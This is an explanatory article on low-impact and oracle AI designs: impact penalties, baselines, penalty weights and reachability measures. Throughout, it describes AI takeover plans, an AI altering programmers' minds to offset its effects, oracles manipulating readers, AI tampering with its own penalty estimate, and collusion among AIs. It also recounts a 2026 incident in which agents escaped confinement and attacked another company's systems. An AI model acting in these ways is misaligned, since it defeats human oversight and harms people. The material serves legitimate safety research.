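# Low-impact AI and oracle AI: limiting an AI's power by restricting its effects and outputs

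## Why limit what an AI can do to the world

Low-impact AI and oracle AI are two families of proposals for making a powerful artificial intelligence (AI) safe without first giving it the right values. A low-impact AI acts in the world, but its designers lower its score if it changes the world too much. An oracle AI only answers questions. Both designs restrict what the AI can do in pursuit of its goal, since that goal may be crude. Researchers began studying them because a goal that is harmless in a weak system can do great damage in a strong one.

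### Three simple goals

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) gives three examples of such goals: make paperclips, filter the spam in this account, and cure this person's cancer. A system of modest ability would pursue them roughly as its makers intended, by improving a factory's output, sorting incoming email, or searching for compounds that attack cancer cells and spare healthy ones.

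Suppose an AI system becomes far more capable but keeps the same goal. If the goal is to make paperclips, and more always count as better, the best plan is now to seize the Earth's resources for paperclip production and then send missions to other planets for more material. If the goal is to stop spam, shutting down the entire internet achieves it. If the goal is to get rid of a patient's cancer, killing her and destroying every cell in her body achieves that too. These plans fitted the wording of the goals from the start, but the weaker system either could not carry them out or never found them.

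A machine clever enough to do this would probably also know what people had meant, but it might not be motivated to act on that knowledge. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) defends an "orthogonality thesis", which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, which can be used to count grains of sand as well as to promote human welfare. The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones people will build. Bostrom does suspect, though, that a machine that cares only about the decimals of pi would be technically easier to make than one that cares about human welfare.

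### Why different goals favour the same steps

Bostrom's second thesis, "instrumental convergence", is that some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. An agent whose goal concerns the future can usually do more to achieve it while running than after being switched off, so it has a reason to stay in operation even if it doesn't fear death. It should also stop people from rewriting its goal, since a later version with a different goal would no longer work toward the present one. Matter, energy and computing power are useful for nearly everything, so it has a reason to gather those too. The paperclip maker, the spam filter and the cancer healer have quite different goals, but each would achieve its goal better with more computers and with nobody able to switch it off.

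Even an AI with a modest goal could have a large effect on the world. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it still cannot be certain that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification, so it can use more resources to check, and then to check its checks. Each round of checking is worth less than the last, but if using resources has no downside for the agent, it never does better by stopping. Similarly, an agent that cares about only one small region of space could use material from everywhere else to build defences around that region.

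This argument depends heavily on expansion being easy enough to be worthwhile. Bostrom acknowledges that agents may not find it worthwhile if they lack technology that makes resources easy to acquire, or if they have rivals of similar strength.

Philosophers also dispute how widely the thesis holds. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, to test it on an agent with random desires. He finds that such an agent leans toward choices that leave less to chance, and toward keeping its present desires, as Bostrom had conjectured. But he does not think its choices are more likely than not to promote its survival or add to its resources. Part of this analysis concerns single choices, where one would expect little convergence anyway, because spare resources help with later choices. Still, Gallow's result is a good reason not to treat the claim about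 "almost any goal" as proven.

There is now some evidence from real systems. In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cyber-security test containing tasks that, by an oversight, had no legitimate solution. More than 1,200 of its language-model agents (language models that can act through tools, for example by running code) took part. They set up an unauthorised message board, and hundreds of them broke out of their confinement and attacked the company Hugging Face's systems. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote an investigation of the episode by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, observed that the agents had worked hard to get better internet access as a generally useful asset, with no narrow plan for how it would help them cheat. That looks much like resource acquisition. Some agents did not try to preserve themselves, however, and gave up their own working environments to pass information to the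 others. Bostrom had anticipated something like this when he wrote that software which can copy itself need not value any particular running copy, provided the goal carries on. This is one episode, and the agents were doing tasks about breaking into computers, so it is hard to judge how far it generalises.

### Adding values or limiting effects

The usual response to the three goals is to add what they left out, so that "make paperclips" becomes "make paperclips and do not kill anyone". A more capable AI can affect more things, so the list has to grow to include not imprisoning anyone, not making people less happy, and not taking away their sense of being free. Armstrong and Levinstein describe research on "Friendly AI" as an attempt to specify these components in as much detail as possible. Other researchers hope that an AI can learn them from human feedback instead. Both approaches require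 getting a large part of human values into the AI before it is powerful enough for the omissions to matter.

Armstrong and Levinstein propose making the AI keep its overall effect on the world small, instead of listing every disaster it must avoid. Such an AI would make a few more paperclips, filter a few more messages or kill a few cancer cells without disturbing anything else. Its designers don't need to foresee each disaster, because any disaster is a large change.

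Naiff and Goel (2023), in their review *Low-impact agency*, hope that "cause little change" is an easier target than the full range of human values. They illustrate the aim with a problem from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. The task is to make an AI put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to their cells, and do nothing else. No present technology can copy a strawberry this way, so an AI that managed it would be powerful. It would also be under control, since it did the task people gave it, and safe, since it did nothing else, which is the requirement that low-impact research concentrates on.

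It may not be possible to leave values out of a measure of impact. Naiff and Goel describe a case in which an AI predicts that its actions will unbalance the Earth very slightly and, over a billion years, shift the orbits of the planets. Measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial in comparison. A measure that ranks killing everyone as the larger impact already contains some judgement about what matters to people. The hope must then be that a rough judgement is enough for a low-impact AI, whereas an AI free to remake the world would need an exact one.

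Limiting an AI's impact also limits the good it can do. Curing a disease everywhere would be a very large change, so a rule that counts changes without distinguishing good from bad would hold the AI back from that too. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge this. People want a low *negative* impact, but nobody can define "negative" in advance.

Impact penalties put this idea into the AI's objective by subtracting a term that grows with how much the AI's actions change the world or what remains achievable in it. The 32-paperclip agent kept acquiring resources because nothing in its objective discouraged it, and an impact penalty is a way to discourage it. Measuring a change requires a point of comparison, which researchers call the baseline, such as the world in which nobody ever switched the AI on. Oracle designs instead limit the AI to giving answers, and many versions also restrict which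 answers it may give.

### States, rewards and the value of an action

The formal work on both families uses a few basic concepts. A *state* is a complete description of everything the model covers at one moment. An *action* is something the AI can do in that state, and doing nothing usually counts as an action. A *transition* rule gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the action. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in every state.

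A *reward function* assigns a number to each action in each state, and the AI's task is to collect as much reward as it can. A *utility function* assigns a number to each way the world could turn out. Since the AI can rarely be sure what will follow from an action, it uses the *expected value*, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a spam filter gets 1 point for deleting spam, loses 5 for deleting a genuine message, and gets 0 for letting anything through. If a message is 90 per cent likely to be spam, the expected value of deleting it is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, so the filter should delete it. At 80 per cent the expected value is −0.2, so the filter should let it through. This reward function has no term for effects on other systems, so the expected value of deleting the message would be the same even if doing so also crashed a neighbour's mail server.

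Most actions matter for what they lead to later. The *value of an action under a given reward* therefore counts the reward it earns at once plus the expected reward afterwards, on the assumption that the AI goes on to act as well as possible for that reward. In symbols, for a reward function $R$, a state $s$ and an action $a$,

$$Q_R(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q_R(s',a')\right]$$

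Here $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ ranges over the actions available there, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

For example, a robot might be in a corridor with a key on the floor. It can always enter the kitchen in one step, but it can enter the storeroom in one step only if it has the key. It earns 10 points the first time it enters the room named in the reward function, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Three possible first steps then have the following values.

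| First step | Value if the reward is for the kitchen | Value if the reward is for the storeroom |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up the key | 9 | 9 |
| Do nothing | 9 | 8.1 |
| Destroy the key | 9 | 0 |

Picking up the key is never worse than the other two steps and is sometimes better, which is a small example of instrumental convergence. The middle column also shows how a crude goal can allow harm. A robot that has to reach the kitchen does equally well whether it destroys the key or leaves it alone. The loss appears only when someone calculates the values under a reward the robot is not pursuing, and several impact penalties are based on this calculation.

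### Agents, tools and oracles

An *agent* pursues a goal by choosing actions for their expected effect on the world. A *tool* carries out a computation and shows the result to a person, who decides what to do next. It does not choose the result for the effect it will have. Calculators and route planners are tools, and in 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that very advanced AI could be one too. An *oracle* is an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions" (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012, *Thinking inside the box*).

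In the cancer case, an agent would order the drug, arrange the treatment and respond to whatever happened. A tool would list candidate compounds and their predicted effects for a doctor to review. An oracle would answer the question "Which compound should we try?"

The definition of an oracle doesn't specify how it works internally. It could compute its replies as a tool does, or it could be an agent whose only available action is to choose the words of the reply. Such an agent still has the instrumental reasons described above, because more computing power would improve its answers and easier questions would improve its score.

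Yudkowsky has argued that every oracle will be agent-like. According to the LessWrong entry *Oracle AI*, his argument is that very few of the many things a system might believe are correct, so a system that ends up with correct beliefs must have some method of selecting them. Such a method is already an optimisation process with a goal. This seems right, but it only establishes the goal of having correct beliefs. The system may or may not also select its *answers* for the effects they will have, and much of the work on oracles tries to ensure that it does not.

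In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky asks whether an oracle AI thinks about the consequences of answering, and whether it cares about them as the questioner does. If it ignores consequences, it will not warn a doctor that the compound it names would also ruin something she values. If it weighs them by standards that differ from hers, it has a reason to word the answer so that she does what suits its own goal.

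### The person who reads the answer

If an oracle's confinement holds, it can affect the world only through the people who read its answers. A doctor might order a compound, an engineer might build a device, or an investor might move money because of an answer. The reader is therefore part of the oracle's *output channel*, the route by which an AI's answers or actions reach the world. Walls, severed network cables and short answers can narrow the rest of that route, but they don't change what a person will do with an answer after reading it.

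A strict impact penalty may leave an AI unable to do anything useful, so one of the designs that Armstrong and Levinstein consider exempts the AI's message from the penalty. The penalty then blocks the other ways the AI could gain influence, but they warn that the message may still be very dangerous.

Any proposal of either kind therefore relies on a person, whether or not its author describes one. This person is generally called the *operator*, someone who runs the AI, asks it questions, judges its answers or decides what to do with them. An operator may have one or all of these roles: a gatekeeper, who controls what gets out; a judge, who scores the answers; a reader, who acts on them; or an owner, who decides what the AI is for.

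## A penalty for making the world differ from one without the AI

Later papers on impact penalties regularly cite Armstrong and Levinstein, whose paper bears the date 2015 and appeared online in 2017. They give the AI this utility function:

$$U = u - \mu R$$

Here $u$ scores the task, such as making paperclips, and $R$ is the penalty, which grows with the AI's impact on the world. The number $\mu$ is the penalty's weight, so each unit of $R$ cancels $\mu$ points of task score. The formula also makes the AI's purpose fairly easy to understand, because the task can stay simple and the intention to limit impact is explicit.

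### Why the task needs a maximum score

If $u$ were the number of paperclips, a large enough pile would outweigh any fixed penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore give $u$ an upper limit, which the AI should be able to approach easily. Suppose $u$ rises to 1 when the AI has made 100 paperclips and then stops rising. An ordinary production run that succeeds 99 per cent of the time has an expected $u$ of 0.99. Seizing the world's factories could add at most 0.01, and a small penalty would outweigh that gain. Bostrom's 32-paperclip agent kept gathering resources for gains like this one.

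The limit has to be within reach of an ordinary run. If $u$ reached 1 only at a trillion clips, an ordinary run would score almost nothing, and the AI would again have a reason to seize the factories.

### The world in which the AI stayed off

The baseline is the world in which the AI never started. To give this world a definite probability, Armstrong and Levinstein send the start-up signal along a wire that passes through something noisy, such as an unstable gas, with a tiny chance of blocking it. $X$ is the event that the signal gets through and the AI starts, and $\neg X$ ("not X") is the event that it doesn't. The AI can compare two sets of predictions, $P(\,\cdot \mid X)$ and $P(\,\cdot \mid \neg X)$, where the bar means "given that". The chance of $\neg X$ can be as low as one in a million, because a probability given $\neg X$ does not depend on how likely $\neg X$ was.

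They mention two complications in footnotes. One is that $X$ is also evidence about the gas. If the gas blocks the signal more often on hot days, then $X$ makes a cool day slightly more likely, although the AI did not cause the cooler weather. Comparing only causal effects would exclude this correlation, but they use ordinary conditional probability for simplicity. The other is that engineers whose machine failed to start would probably try again. The world given $\neg X$ would then soon contain a running AI too, and the AI could count a takeover as no change because the same thing would have happened a day later. They cite other work on ways to make the AI disregard these later attempts.

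They also put the AI in a sealed box so that people can't see whether it is running. Most proposals for boxing an AI aim to stop it from reaching the outside world, but in this design the penalty is supposed to do that. Without the box, engineers might celebrate, journalists might report the news and investors might buy shares before the AI had chosen any action. With the box, any visible difference between the two worlds comes from the AI's decisions. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) note in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that later work used a slightly different baseline, in which the AI is present but does nothing, so the effects of its mere presence are not counted. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), penalising departures from inaction is still the typical method in research on side effects.

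Penalizing an AI for differences from a world in which it did nothing can give it a reason to undo the good it has done. The online encyclopedia Arbital's article *low impact* describes a hypothetical AI that cures cancer and then acts to keep the yearly death statistics where they would have been without the cure. The AI might also alter its programmers' minds so that they behave as though it had done nothing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) reports a mild form of this "offsetting" in a small simulated world and proposes a different baseline to prevent it.

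### Every action changes something

The hardest part of the design is $R$. Every action moves particles, those particles move others, and the differences spread for as long as the universe lasts. At the finest scale, the world given $X$ therefore always differs from the world given $\neg X$. If $R$ counted all these differences, every action would receive the same maximum penalty. Subtracting the same number from every option leaves their order unchanged, so the AI would behave as if it had no penalty. The Arbital article adds that this problem might not show up in testing. A weak AI with a crude model of the world would find that most of its actions affect only a few things, and it would behave well. The penalty would stop working once the AI had learned enough physics to see that each of its actions affects everything else.

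Chaotic processes cause a similar problem on a larger scale. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on election day. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, partly for that reason votes for the other candidate, and so decides a very close election. They don't think this should count as a high impact, because many minor events could have swung such an election. They propose comparing probabilities in advance. If each candidate has a 50 per cent chance whatever the voter eats, the breakfast has no predictable effect on who wins.

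The Arbital article raises the objection that this might allow the AI to release poison as long as nobody can tell who will be hurt. Whether it does depends on what $R$ compares. Even if nobody can predict who the victims will be, a rise in the number of deaths is predictable, so a measure that includes total deaths would still register the poison.

The remedy also becomes less effective as the AI becomes more capable. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent with a very good physics engine can trace the detailed consequences of ordinary actions, so it is uncertain about fewer of them. Making the agent worse at prediction would not be a good solution, because it has to predict side effects to avoid them. In 2021 they knew of no impact penalty based on comparing probabilities, and they recommended research on one.

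### Twenty billion questions

The first measure that Armstrong and Levinstein propose describes the world by an enormous number of unrelated variables. Their examples are the air pressure in Dhaka, the average brightness of the night at the South Pole, the speed at which Jupiter's moon Io rotates, and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They want millions or billions of these. Two worlds that agree on all the variables count as the same world, a step called *coarse-graining*. If $V$ is a full list of values, the penalty is

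$$R = \max_V \left| P(V \mid X) - P(V \mid \neg X) \right|$$

which is the largest change that the AI makes to the probability of any such list. With only one variable, whether the pressure in Dhaka is above average tomorrow, the two possible values might each have probability 0.5 without the AI. If the AI's plan made them 0.9 and 0.1, $R$ would be 0.4.

Nobody has to measure the variables, since the AI only estimates how its plan would change them. The definitions don't have to be exact either. The stock exchange variable could be whatever signal comes down a particular wire, because it only has to be one of many things that a large plan would disturb. The designers must leave out variables that directly reflect the AI's presence, such as its own electricity use, but they can include the whole county's electricity use if the AI's share is too small to stand out from normal variation.

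An AI that already controlled the world could set all the variables to their usual values and incur no penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge this, and say that an AI's attempt to gain such control has to show up in the variables before it succeeds. They expect every added variable to make a loophole harder to find, since a harmful plan would have to satisfy all the constraints at once.

The formula as written does not quite achieve this. With 20 yes-or-no variables, each as likely to be yes as no, there are 1,048,576 possible lists of values, each with a probability of about one in a million. If the AI seizes control of one variable and fixes it at yes, half the lists become impossible and the other half become twice as likely. No single list's probability changes by more than about one in a million, so $R$ is practically zero, and adding variables makes it smaller still. $R$ comes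 near 1 only when the AI fixes almost every variable. Comparing groups of lists as well as single ones fixes the problem. The probability of the group in which the seized variable is yes rises from 0.5 to 1, so $R$ becomes 0.5. The paper allows for "softer" versions of the maximum, but doesn't discuss this problem.

Naiff and Goel change the measure to compare the variables' values directly and penalize the largest expected difference. The penalty then applies even if the AI seizes only one variable, but chaos becomes a problem again. If chance plays out separately in the two worlds and there are 20 variables, each with two equally likely values, at least one will almost always differ even when the AI has done nothing.

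### What people would want to know about the AI

A second measure considers how useful it would be to learn that the AI is on. For most people, learning that a low-impact AI is running somewhere should matter no more than learning any other random fact. Armstrong and Levinstein take a large set $\mathcal{U}$ of utility functions, each standing for something that somebody might care about, and a large set $\mathcal{F}$ of other facts about the world. The penalty is

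$$R = \max_{u' \in \mathcal{U},\; S \subset \mathcal{F}} \left| \mathbb{E}(u' \mid S, X) - \mathbb{E}(u' \mid S, \neg X) \right|$$

The AI calculates the expected value of each $u'$ given that it is on and given that it is off, and the penalty $R$ is the largest difference between the two. If the expected score for human survival were 0.99 without the AI and 0.05 with it, $R$ would be at least 0.94. The extra facts $S$ prevent effects from cancelling out. For example, a plan might help whales if one party wins the next election and harm them equally if the other wins. Its average effect on whales is zero, but a difference appears when $S$ includes the election result.

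This measure is closer to what people mean by an important change, but somebody has to choose $\mathcal{U}$. The paper suggests that the AI, or another superintelligent system, should select a set of utility functions that probably includes those of actual or potential humans, and that the designers should then add others in case some are missing. They would have to exclude functions that depend directly on whether the AI is on. The set could also be too broad. Because the formula takes the largest difference over $\mathcal{U}$, one function that depends only on the position of a certain pebble would give the maximum penalty to any plan that moves the pebble.

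### Leaving no trace

The third measure is based on detectability. If someone lived in nineteenth-century London and no record of any kind remains of them, they probably had very little impact. Armstrong and Levinstein apply this test to the AI by imagining an ideal reasoner that examines the world 50 years later and tries to work out whether the AI was ever on. The real AI cannot do this calculation, so it estimates what the ideal reasoner would conclude.

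A reasoner with all the evidence might always detect the AI, however careful it had been. The revised version therefore reveals the evidence in random samples and measures the proportion, $\rho$, that the reasoner needs before the evidence is ten times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. A very small sample would be enough to detect an AI that had covered the planet in factories, but the reasoner might need most of the data to detect a discreet one.

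The paper mistakenly sets $R$ equal to the smallest sufficient $\rho$, which is large when the AI is hard to detect. Subtracting $\mu R$ would then penalize the AI more for being hard to detect and encourage it to leave traces. Using $1 - \rho$ instead would give the intended result.

The threshold of ten is arbitrary, as they say, and the choice could matter. Suppose a nuclear war has a 10 per cent chance of happening without the AI, and the AI raises this to 90 per cent. For a reasoner who learns only that the war took place, that event is nine times as likely with the AI as without it, which is just under the threshold. Other evidence might well expose the AI, but it is harder to detect when the disaster could easily have happened anyway.

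### Comparing whole distributions

The last group of measures compares the general shape of the two probability distributions, without using variables, utility functions or detectives. Without the AI, the future could go in many directions. A powerful AI that pursued its goal without restraint would steer the future toward a few outcomes, so the distribution given $X$ would be much narrower. The designers could compare averages, spreads and peaks. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that the AI might find a future that has the right statistical shape but serves its own goal in every detail.

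The standard way to compare two distributions is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_w P(w) \log \frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence averages the logarithm of $P(w)/Q(w)$ over possible worlds $w$. It is infinite if $P$ gives some world a positive probability and $Q$ gives it zero. This always happens here, because a world in which the AI started has zero probability given $\neg X$, and a world in which it failed to start has zero probability given $X$. The divergence is therefore infinite in both directions, even if the AI starts and then does nothing. Since every plan gets an infinite penalty, the penalty cannot help the AI choose between them.

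They suggest trying a bounded measure from a family called Bregman divergences, and leave open whether it would work. The simplest member adds up the squared differences between each world's probability with the AI and its probability without it. If 1,000 worlds are equally likely without the AI and 1,000 different worlds are equally likely with it, the total is 0.002. If the AI makes a single different world certain, the total is 1.001, so the measure does detect a narrowing of the future. But the total would still be 0.002 if the 1,000 worlds with the AI were all terrible.

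### Choosing the weight

Even with a good measure of impact, someone has to choose the weight $\mu$. Suppose the AI has three plans. It can do nothing, which scores $u = 0$ and $R = 0$. It can do what its designers intended, with $u = 0.5$ and $R = 0.1$. Or it can take over the world, with $u = 1$ and $R = 0.9$. The table gives the total $U = u - \mu R$ for three values of $\mu$.

| Plan | $\mu = 0.5$ | $\mu = 2$ | $\mu = 6$ |
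|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | **0** | **0** |
| Intended act | 0.45 | **0.3** | −0.1 |
| Takeover | **0.55** | −0.8 | −4.4 |

With a penalty weight $\mu$ of 0.5 the AI takes over, with 2 it does what its designers intended, and with 6 it does nothing. The intended act scores higher than doing nothing when $0.5 - 0.1\mu > 0$, or $\mu < 5$. It scores higher than takeover when $0.5 - 0.1\mu > 1 - 0.9\mu$, or $\mu > 0.625$. The AI therefore does what its designers intended for any $\mu$ between 0.625 and 5.

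Now suppose the intended act has more impact, with $R = 0.5$. It beats doing nothing only if $\mu$ is below 1, and it beats takeover only if $\mu$ is above 1.25, so no value of $\mu$ makes the AI choose it. As the designers lower the weight, the AI does nothing until $\mu$ reaches about 1.11, and then it takes over. In this example the designers can get the intended act only if its impact is below 0.45, because otherwise takeover gives more task score per unit of impact.

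The natural way to find the weight is to start with a very high one and lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein do not consider this especially safe, because the AI might do nothing through a million reductions and the next one might skip the safe range. Lindner and colleagues make the same point about any fixed step size. If the intended act has $R = 0.4$, for instance, the safe range runs only from 1 to 1.25. Designers who start at 2.3 and lower the weight by 0.5 each time will try 1.8, 1.3 and 0.8. The AI does nothing at 1.3 and takes over at 0.8. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight with one that the system adjusts as it runs.

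Armstrong and Levinstein's more basic worry is that a safe range may not exist. Once people can tell that the AI has done something, they will report it and argue about it, which could affect economic policy, philosophy and the whole future development of AI. The AI can foresee much of that, so even a modest success may have a high $R$, like the intended act in the second version of the example. *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* raises a similar doubt about an AI that people build to help them through a complex and rapidly changing world. Such an AI is supposed to make a large difference, and it is unclear in what sense the terrible outcomes would involve more impact than the good ones.

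Changing the penalty's weight also cannot correct a measure that ranks plans wrongly. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant run by an AI that is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. One reaction produces a little toxic waste and another produces a lot of harmless oxygen, so the AI prefers the toxic one. Unless the weight is high enough to make the AI shut the plant down, it risks releasing poison.

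### Making exceptions for the good effects

People often have a much clearer idea of the good they want from an AI than of all the harm it might do, so Armstrong and Levinstein try to exempt those specific good effects from the penalty.

A penalty that exempted every consequence of completing the task would also exempt harmful ones. In the Arbital article's example, an AI has to paint all cars pink, and people should be free to notice and enjoy their pink cars. But if the paint consists of self-copying microscopic machines, their copying is also a consequence of the painting, and they might consume everything else. Telling these consequences apart seems to require judging which are good, and impact penalties were supposed to make such judgements unnecessary.

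The article's fallback is to have the AI list the large effects of a plan and ask its operators about them. In the discussion below the article, one participant argues that the AI could learn to predict which changes people would object to, using "big change" as a warning sign. Another replies that the list would be too long. Ten people who each make 4 detailed and 40 quick checks can examine 440 items a day, so they would never reach a catastrophe that the AI had ranked thousandth. This reply assumes that the AI is poor at telling dangerous changes from merely large ones, and the two participants disagree about that.

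A narrower exception covers only the AI's message, $O$. A backup system produces a random message if the AI fails to start, so that any given message has at least some chance of appearing without the AI. The penalty then compares worlds in which the *same* message came out:

$$R = \max_V \left| P(V \mid X, O) - P(V \mid \neg X, O) \right|$$

Suppose the AI sends the design for a machine, people build it, and it kills them. If the random system had produced the same design, people would have built the same machine and the same deaths would have occurred, so the penalty is zero. If the AI also copies itself onto other computers, it is penalized for that, because the random system would not have done so. The message is as dangerous as it would be without the penalty. Oracle designs are meant to address that danger by limiting the AI to a short list of allowed answers.

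### A lucky guess

Another exception allows the AI to succeed at its task. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine that the AI recommends one stock out of a thousand, and that a stock is picked at random if the AI fails to start. A year later, if the chosen stock has outperformed all the others, the AI's owners announce that the advice was good. Call this announcement $A$. A random pick leads to it one time in a thousand, so $P(A \mid \neg X) = 1/1000$. The penalty compares worlds with and without the AI in which $A$ happened. The AI is therefore free to choose the winning stock, as long as the world afterwards resembles one in which the random pick happened to win. Armstrong and Levinstein call this a "probability pump", because the AI raises the probability of a good outcome that could have happened without it.

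The announcement is easier to define than wealth, but making it the AI's goal would be dangerous, since the AI could force people to make it. Armstrong and Levinstein use it only to identify success in the world without the AI, where nobody has that reason to fake it. They also want success to be reasonably likely in that world, because otherwise most announcements could be false. Suppose the owners make the announcement by mistake in one case out of 10,000. If the chance of real success is 1 in 1,000, about one announcement in eleven is false. If the chance is one in a million, about 99 per cent are false, and the AI would have to make the world resemble one in which the owners made the announcement by mistake.

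This limits how much help people can get. If they asked for five winning stocks in a row and announced success only after the fifth, random picks would succeed once in $10^{15}$ attempts. The AI would then be aiming for an outcome that fraud or error explains far better than luck. The method seems suited to occasional advice that a person might have guessed anyway.

### Two AIs and an asteroid

Some tasks need a large impact that nobody could have achieved by luck. In Armstrong and Levinstein's example, a laser could deflect an asteroid heading for Earth if someone knew where to aim. A single low-impact AI would not help, because saving the planet is a very large change. They therefore use two AIs, Alice and Bob. Alice computes the laser's horizontal coordinate and Bob the vertical one. Each AI's goals concern only the possible worlds in which the other failed to start.

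Alice reasons that if Bob is off, the vertical coordinate will be wrong and the laser will miss. Giving the correct horizontal coordinate would then satisfy her task and change almost nothing, so she gives it. Bob reasons the same way. But both are on, so the laser hits the asteroid and saves the world, even though each AI expected to have almost no impact. Hiding something dangerous in the coordinates should still count against Alice, since it would do harm even with Bob off.

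Armstrong had presented this design in an online post, *high impact from low impact*, where readers raised objections. One pointed out that the correct vertical coordinate might reach the laser another way. If each coordinate has 1,000 possible values and the vertical one is random, a correct horizontal coordinate raises the chance of a hit from one in a million to one in a thousand. This chance is small but not zero, so a very strict penalty could still stop Alice. Another reader doubted that anyone who can already make an AI act on a false belief needs two coordinates. Armstrong answered that "deflect the asteroid without undue impact" is hard to define, while reduced impact and a false belief are each easier, and the design combines them.

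A third reader's objection looks more serious. If Bob is off, the asteroid hits, and almost nothing Alice did beforehand matters. Alice could run a fraudulent investment scheme to buy computers, and it would count as low impact as long as nobody wanted their money back before the collision. But Bob is really on, so the asteroid misses and the damage from the scheme remains. The low-impact requirement is weak here because Alice compares two worlds that both end in disaster.

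In a follow-up post, *high impact from low impact continued*, Armstrong himself identified what he called a critical flaw. Alice might build a robot that gives the right coordinate if Bob is off and does something else entirely if Bob is on. He proposed requiring that even a superintelligent observer could not tell from Alice's output that Bob's state was important, but said the idea still had holes. According to the paper, a related difficulty arises if the two AIs are robots that can walk around and see each other running. Each then has to act on an assumption that it can see is false, and its behaviour becomes unpredictable.

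Alice might not learn a general concept of low impact from the worlds where Bob is off and then apply it to the real one, because "nothing happens if Bob is off, and a nuclear war starts if Bob is on" also fits everything she could learn from those worlds. People find this concept artificial, but Armstrong and Levinstein know of no easy rule that excludes such concepts and keeps the natural ones. In a later version, *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact*, the AIs design the motives of a robot that can move and see, and the laser cuts the odds of a collision by only a factor of about ten.

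In a comment on Armstrong's *[LINK] Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017), the researcher Vanessa Kosoy questioned whether the example needs a low-impact AI at all. She wrote that people who have a mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid can ask an oracle a purely mathematical question. If they have no model and the AI must work out the physics, a "correct" coordinate could work by influencing the world in a way nobody intended.

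### Known faults

Armstrong and Levinstein end with their own list of problems. One is that the AI may find a loophole its designers missed, which is also a risk for attempts to specify human values in full. They expect careful analysis to reduce this risk.

A more specific problem is that the AI calculates the penalty $R$ itself, and if it can modify itself, it might change how it estimates the probabilities involved. One reply is that an AI committed to low impact would make sure its later versions were too, but this is not fully reassuring. If careless programmers defined the estimate as "the output of that box over there", the AI could lower its penalty by altering the box. Naiff and Goel think this incentive is stronger than the usual one to tamper with a reward signal, because an AI that convinces itself that its plans have no impact is free to carry them out, while one that corrupts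 its reward gets only a better score.

Many low-impact AIs could also have a large impact together. The Arbital article credits Armstrong with an example in which two AIs have the same task, and each will do all of it if the other fails. Each can then reason that its own work makes no difference, since the other would otherwise have done it. The asteroid design deliberately relies on AIs having a larger impact together than separately, so it is hard to prevent this without breaking the design. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist and what they produce, but they call this a patch. They would prefer a proof that no further problems exist, because people stop patching an idea when they run out of objections, which may be before it is safe.

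*World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* argues against the whole approach of comparing states of the world. Its examples of important events include being locked in a room, losing one's sight and failing a critical exam. Each event leaves the objects in the world much the same, and a billion variables about air pressure and stock prices would hardly change. These events matter to the person because they change what that person can achieve.

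## Penalties for changing what remains possible

Krakovna and colleagues defined a computable measure of losses such as being locked in a room. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) extended the idea from the states an agent can reach to the goals it can achieve. Both penalties keep the overall form of Armstrong and Levinstein's $U = u - \mu R$, but researchers could compute them, at least in small simulated worlds, and see how an agent behaved under each version.

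### Losing access to other states

The *reachability* of one state from another measures how quickly and reliably the agent could get there if it tried:

$$\mathrm{Reach}(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

Here $x$ is the agent's current state, $y$ is the target state, and $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps the agent needs to get from $x$ to $y$ under policy $\pi$. The discount factor $\gamma_r$ lowers the reachability of distant states. If $\gamma_r$ is 0.9, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.81, and a state the agent can never get to has a reachability of 0. If $\gamma_r$ is 1, reachability is the probability that the agent ever gets to $y$, regardless of how long it takes.

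A simple penalty would penalize the agent according to how hard it is to return to the baseline state. This penalty reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so an agent that had broken one vase could break a hundred more without further penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues tested this penalty in a small grid where a box blocks the way to a goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner and can never get it out. On a slightly longer route, it pushes the box to the right and could later push it back, but the agent would then be standing on the other side of the box. Since it cannot restore the baseline exactly on either route, both get the maximum penalty, and the agent takes the shorter one.

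*Relative reachability* averages the losses over all states instead:

$$d(s_t; b_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\max\big(\mathrm{Reach}(b_t;s) - \mathrm{Reach}(s_t;s),\;0\big)$$

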